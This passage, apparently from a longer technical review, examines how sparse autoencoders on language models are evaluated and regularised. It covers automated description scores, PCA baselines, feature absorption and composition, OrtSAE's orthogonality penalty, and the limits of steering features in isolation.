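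Tens of thousands of features are too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use another language model to do it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gave a model passages that activate a feature and asked it to describe the feature. The model then used its description to predict the feature's activations on other text, and the feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Among the first five features in one layer, the one for the number 5 scored 0.57, and the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

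*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test. For each feature, the judge receives 14 passages, 10 random and 4 that activate the feature, and uses the feature's description to pick out the active ones. The score is the share of passages classified correctly. Always answering "inactive" would score about 71%, so a score of 80% is only about 9 points better than that.

These scores also depend heavily on details of the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text, the random choice of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. For the prediction-based score on a small model, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. In most of the tests, the ten best features under two different choices of examples overlapped about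 as much as they would by chance. Average scores were steadier, so a large gap between two methods can still reflect a real difference, but small gaps and high scores for single features are unreliable.

### Principal components as a natural experiment

Principal components are exactly uncorrelated, so they provide a test of complete decorrelation without sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues scored the interpretability of 150 features from each of several methods applied to the same activations. SAE features scored far higher than principal components, independent components, random directions or the model's raw dimensions. The advantage shrank in later layers. Independent components did about as well by the fourth layer, and the SAE brought minimal improvement in the last.

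Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and principal components fitted to 200 million activations. The SAE features again scored significantly higher than principal components, individual neurons and raw activations.

In both studies, exact decorrelation was not enough to make the dimensions of a language model as readable as sparse features. This does not show that decorrelation is useless, because the methods differ in several other ways. An SAE has many more features than PCA has components. A principal component also takes both positive and negative values, so one description may have to cover two opposite meanings. It is almost never exactly zero, so it is poorly suited to a test of whether a feature is active.

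Comparing principal components with the raw dimensions would test decorrelation more directly, since the two sets are the same size and neither is sparse. Both studies include these baselines, but their stated conclusions are about the sparse features.

Another experiment by Cunningham and colleagues better isolates the effect of sparsity. They edited a model's activations on sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" to make its prediction match the one for a sentence with a different name. Producing the same change took fewer edits with SAE features than with principal components. An autoencoder of the same kind trained without the sparsity term had no such advantage, so the extra dimensions alone do not explain the SAE's result.

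As a control, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The trained model's features got only slightly higher description scores than the random model's, although they were much better at identifying concepts such as a writer's profession. A good description score therefore shows that someone can describe when a feature is active, but not that the feature reflects something the model has learned.

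### Correlated activations and similar directions

For an SAE, "decorrelation" can refer to either of two penalties. The first is the correlation penalty discussed so far, which acts on the values of the features across many tokens. The second acts on the angles between the directions the features write to. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are two columns of the decoder, it penalises their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert w_j \rVert}$$

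Two features that always activate together can have perpendicular directions, and two that never do can have almost the same direction, so either penalty can be low while the other is high. Both penalties are exactly zero for principal components, so their low interpretability scores are also evidence that perpendicular directions are not enough.

The angles are much easier to calculate than the correlations because they depend only on the decoder's weights. Correlations require data, and each sparse feature is rarely active in a minibatch. If 70 of 65,536 features are active per token, the average feature is active about twice in a minibatch of 2,048 tokens. Two unrelated features that are each active this often are active on the same token in only about one minibatch in 430. Their estimated correlation is around 0.5 in that minibatch and nearly zero in the rest.

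### A correlation penalty without a decoder

*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, from January 2026, applies the penalty to activations. Its model has a single layer of units and no decoder. A low output $d_j$ means that unit $j$ matches the input well, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sum_j e^{-d_j} \;-\; \lambda_{\text{var}}\sum_j \log \mathrm{Var}(d_j) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{tc}}\,\lVert \mathrm{Corr}(d) - I \rVert_F^2$$

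The first term is low when at least one unit matches the input. The other two, introduced earlier, keep the units from becoming constant or correlated. Despite its name, the model has not been tested on a language model. It was trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, with 64 units and both weights set to 1.

The paper tested versions of the loss with different terms removed, using three random seeds for each. In the table, "redundancy" is the value of the correlation penalty.

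| Terms in the loss | Dead units | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Match only | 64 of 64 | – |
| Match and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| Match, variance and correlation | 0 | 29 |
| Variance and correlation | 0 | 28 |

The drop from 1,875 to 29 means the typical correlation across all pairs fell from 0.68 to 0.08, so the penalty does prevent units from duplicating one another. But training minimised this same quantity, so the result doesn't show whether the units became easier to interpret.

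The paper also compares the full model with an ordinary SAE. A simple classifier identified 93.4% of digits from the full model's outputs and 90.3% from the SAE's, compared with about 92% from the raw pixels. Pictures of the full model's weights look like digits, whereas those of the SAE's encoder look mostly like noise. Neither result can be attributed to the correlation penalty, because the two models have entirely different losses. The comparison of pictures is also biased towards the full model, since an SAE's structure may be in its decoder, as the paper acknowledges. A fairer test would compare pictures and accuracy for the same model with and without the third term.

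### How concepts that occur together mislead an SAE

Sparsity helps to determine the directions of the latent axes, but these directions can be wrong when concepts occur together. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argues that the sparsity term can make an SAE learn common combinations of concepts instead of the individual concepts.

Suppose "red" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length one, and a passage about a red square contains both at strength 1. Two separate features add 2 to the sparsity term. A single feature for "red square", pointing halfway between the two directions, has a strength of 1.41 and adds only that amount. The more often the concepts occur together, the more the SAE gains from a combined feature. This problem is called feature composition.

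In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations of features by training one SAE on the decoder directions of another. They found that features in large SAEs often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

A related problem, feature absorption, arises when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so exact features for both would be active whenever a passage mentions a pig. The SAE can activate one feature instead of two by learning a "pig" feature whose output also includes the mammal direction, and a "mammal" feature that stays off for pigs. Someone reading the label "mammal" would not know about this gap. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that could be active on 95% of such tokens and fail to activate on an arbitrary 5%. They measure absorption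 as the share of the SAE's information about a first letter that comes from features other than the main ones for that letter.

A correlation penalty on activations would encourage absorption. If 10% of passages mention a mammal and 2% mention a pig, exact on-off features for the two have a correlation of 0.43. After absorption, the two features are never active together and their correlation is −0.04, which makes the squared correlation about 100 times smaller. The penalty again conflicts with correlated factors, and this is hard to avoid because many concepts in language imply others.

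An angle penalty discourages absorption. A "pig" feature that has absorbed "mammal" points partly in the mammal direction, so the cosine between the two features is well above zero. If the pig and mammal parts are perpendicular and equally strong, the cosine is 0.71. Combined features such as "red square" overlap with their component features in the same way.

### OrtSAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, built a penalty on this idea. At each training step they divide the features at random into groups of 8,192. For every feature, they find the largest cosine with any other feature in its group, square it and average the results:

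$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(\max_{j \neq i}\cos(w_i, w_j)\Bigr)^2$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $j$ runs over the group that contains $i$. The penalty therefore acts on near neighbours and mostly ignores pairs that are already far apart. The groups save a great deal of computation. Calculating the penalty only at every fifth step gave similar results, and with smaller groups it made training just 4% slower than with BatchTopK.

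In the main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, absorption was 65% lower than with BatchTopK. The table shows results for layer 20 of Gemma and of Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. "Nearest cosine" is the average cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour. Matryoshka SAEs are an alternative design in which small, nested groups of features are also trained to reconstruct the activations on their own, so that the first features represent broad concepts.

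| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Nearest cosine | Absorption | Bias removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Llama, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.151 |
| Llama, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.191 |

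The bias-removal test starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Switching off the features most related to gender should make the classifier rely on profession instead. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves.

OrtSAE cut absorption by 57% on Gemma's layer 20 and 53% on Llama's, while making reconstruction only slightly worse. The cosine similarity between its features and their nearest neighbours is close to what random directions would have, which is about 0.09 in Gemma. But the Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than OrtSAE even though their features were closer together, so widening the angles between features is neither the only way to reduce absorption nor the most effective.

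All three designs had comparable description scores. The test can hardly detect the gaps that absorption leaves in a feature, so these scores are compatible with the drop in absorption. If a feature described as "mammals" fails to activate on pigs, a judge will still correctly classify passages about dogs and whales, and few of the random passages will mention pigs. The scores therefore provide no evidence that the penalty makes individual features easier to describe, but the absorption results suggest that it makes some descriptions more accurate.

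Korznikov and colleagues also report less feature composition, which they measured with a second SAE like that of Leask and colleagues. The second SAE explained 34% of the variance in OrtSAE's directions on Gemma's layer 20, compared with 49% for BatchTopK. This is weaker evidence than the absorption results, because nearly perpendicular directions have little in common for a second SAE to use, whether or not they are meaningful.

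### Almost orthogonal features and isolated changes

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalise angles for a different reason. They want to change one feature without disturbing the others. If $f_j$ and $f_k$ are directions of length one, raising feature $j$ by $\delta$ changes the activations along $f_k$ by $\delta\, f_j \cdot f_k$. The total squared interference is

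$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} (f_j \cdot f_k)^2$$

The total squared disturbance to other features cannot be zero for every feature when there are more features than dimensions. With 65,536 features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, its average is at least $27.4\,\delta^2$, and random directions give only slightly more, $28.4\,\delta^2$. Each individual disturbance is then tiny, since the typical cosine between two features is 0.02. The penalty's practical benefit comes from removing the few large cosines.

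Miller and colleagues trained four SAEs with different penalty weights, inserted each into Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics problems. They found 12 features for male first names, switched one off and another on, and checked whether the new name appeared in the model's answer. They ran 3,960 of these tests, using 30 problems. The new name appeared 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one. The share of correct answers did not change significantly. In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, replacements also succeeded more often with a stronger penalty.

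The evidence for fewer side effects is less consistent. With the strongest penalty, the edited answers shared slightly more wording with the originals than they did without a penalty (0.773 compared with 0.763), but at the two weaker settings they shared less. The confidence intervals cover differences between test problems but not between training runs, since there was only one SAE per penalty weight. Replacing a name is also an easy test of isolation because, as Miller and colleagues note, the name doesn't affect the arithmetic.

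Interpretability did not change significantly. Given five passages, a judge matched a description to the right one 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The SAE with the strongest penalty used only about two thirds as many features as the SAE with no penalty. Because the language model was adapted to the SAE, the results do not show that the same penalty would give a better interpretation of an unmodified model.

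### Treating all pairs alike

Neither angle penalty distinguishes duplicate features from related concepts. If a language model represents "pig" and "mammal" with similar directions, forcing the features apart moves at least one away from the direction the model uses, by the same geometry as for height and weight.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies the penalty only to broad, top-level features, to avoid having several features for "dog". The penalty compares the direction that activates one feature with the direction another writes to. A feature's own read and write directions can differ. For example, features that write to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but if the first reads along (1, −0.75) and the second along (0, 1.25), neither responds to what the other writes. Related features can therefore keep similar write directions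 without interfering, provided there are no more of them than dimensions. The paper reports that the penalty greatly reduced the number of unused features, which is useful but does not measure interpretability.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead changes how the SAE selects features. The SAE selects one feature, subtracts what that feature explains, and finds the next one in the remainder. This favours perpendicular directions between broad and specific concepts, but allows concepts at the same level to have similar directions.

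### Tracking a concept and controlling it

Correlations describe when features are active in ordinary text. The effect of changing a feature depends on how the model's later layers use the direction that feature writes to. Two features can be uncorrelated in text and still affect the same part of the output.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025) examined this difference using concepts such as sentiment, subject area and tense. Each feature tracked at most one concept, but changing a feature inside the model generally affected several, even when the SAE had been trained on text in which the concepts were unrelated. The features acted on separate parts of the activation space, so keeping their directions apart was also not enough to control the concepts separately.

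OrtSAE's results on a test called RAVEL support the same conclusion. The test checks, for example, whether changing features can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there. On layer 12 of Gemma, the cosines between nearest features were 2.7 times lower in OrtSAE than in BatchTopK, but OrtSAE, BatchTopK and the Matryoshka SAE had similar RAVEL scores. Anyone who plans to use a feature to control a model should therefore change it and measure the effect on every concept that matters, including those that should stay the same.
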